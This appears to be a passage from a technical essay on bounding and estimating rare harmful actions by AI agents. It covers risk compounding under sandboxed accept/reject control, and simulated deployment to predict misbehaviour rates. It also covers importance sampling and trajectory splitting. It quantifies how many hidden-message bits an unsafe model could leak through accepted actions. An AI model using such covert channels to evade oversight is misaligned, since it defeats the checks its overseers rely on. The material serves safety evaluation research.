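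The row with five segments shows a possible compromise, in which the agent works in a sandbox for ten steps and the software then accepts or rejects the whole segment. The risk factor depends on how often the software makes actions permanent. If it needs to do so only five times, the guarantee stays useful even if the agent takes hundreds of steps in between.

Compounding also weakens the limit on hidden messages. With two rounds, an unsafe model can leak at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits through each accepted action, or up to 79 bits over 50 actions. That is more than the 67 bits taken up by a fictitious 20-digit card number that Kalai and colleagues hid in an experiment with generated images.

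The total grows much more slowly if each harmful act is a single action, such as deleting a backup. *TRACE* (2026) bounds the chance of at least one unsafe turn by the sum of the chances for each turn. If the safe model takes a harmful action with probability at most ε after any history, including histories the unsafe model helped to shape, then the total risk over 50 steps with two rounds each is at most 50 × 2 × ε = 100ε.

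*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts from a guarantee that each turn is safe with probability at least p, so all k turns are safe with probability at least pᵏ. For p = 0.99 and 50 turns, this bound is about 61%. The paper gets a tighter bound by grouping similar stages of a conversation. Neither this approach nor the sum covers harm that builds up from actions that each look harmless, unless the test for harm considers earlier actions.

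### Rare failures in simulated environments

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers ordinary chats and coding agents. For the chats, OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a new one. Across several GPT-5 models, the predicted rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were about tenfold.

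OpenAI then used 120,000 trajectories from its employees' work with GPT-5.4 to predict how coding agents based on GPT-5.5 would behave. Running the tools for real could have been dangerous, so another language model simulated their responses. The simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and some read-only live sources. With this access, simulated runs passed as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%, and a model classifying runs as simulated or real did little better than chance.

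As a check, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past work and got rates of misbehaviour that roughly matched the real ones. But the histories came from GPT-5.4, and a new model may encounter different situations. Correcting for this would require an importance weight over the whole history. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Even if 120,000 independent runs showed no harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm would be about one in 40,000, and it would apply only to the simulated tools.

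A tester who controls the environment can make difficult situations more common instead of changing the model. The model's factors then cancel, leaving only the environment's probabilities in the weight, which the tester has set. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses such weights for a walking robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs.

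 Plain sampling would take about 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures.

In the disk example, the tester could have a simulated tool leave out the backup label in half of the runs and give each of those runs a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. Estimating the probability of 0.0054 with a typical error of 10% would then take about 640 runs instead of 18,400. The tester only needs to run the agent, so the method works even when the reasoning is hidden. It helps when the environment makes the failure rare, but not when the model rarely makes the harmful choice.

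To study choices the model rarely makes, the tester can save promising runs and continue each one several times. Liu and colleagues do this for text, and a sandbox that can be restored would allow it for agents. According to *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), the main requirement is that each copy must continue from the saved state with fresh randomness.

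Suppose a harmful trajectory has to pass three stages, each with probability 0.01, so its overall probability is one in a million. The tester starts 1,000 runs. About ten pass the first stage, and the tester copies these to get 1,000 runs again. The tester does the same after the second stage, so the three stages take 3,000 partial runs in total. The estimate has a typical error of about 57%. Plain sampling would need about three million full runs to be as accurate. At the average speed in *RippleCP*, the 2,000 restores needed for the copying would take a little over five hours if done one after another.

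The tester has to recognise the stages, but doesn't need to know the probabilities of tokens or tool responses. An outsider could try this on some commercial models by sending back the same encrypted reasoning and tool result many times, as long as the tools run in the outsider's own sandbox.
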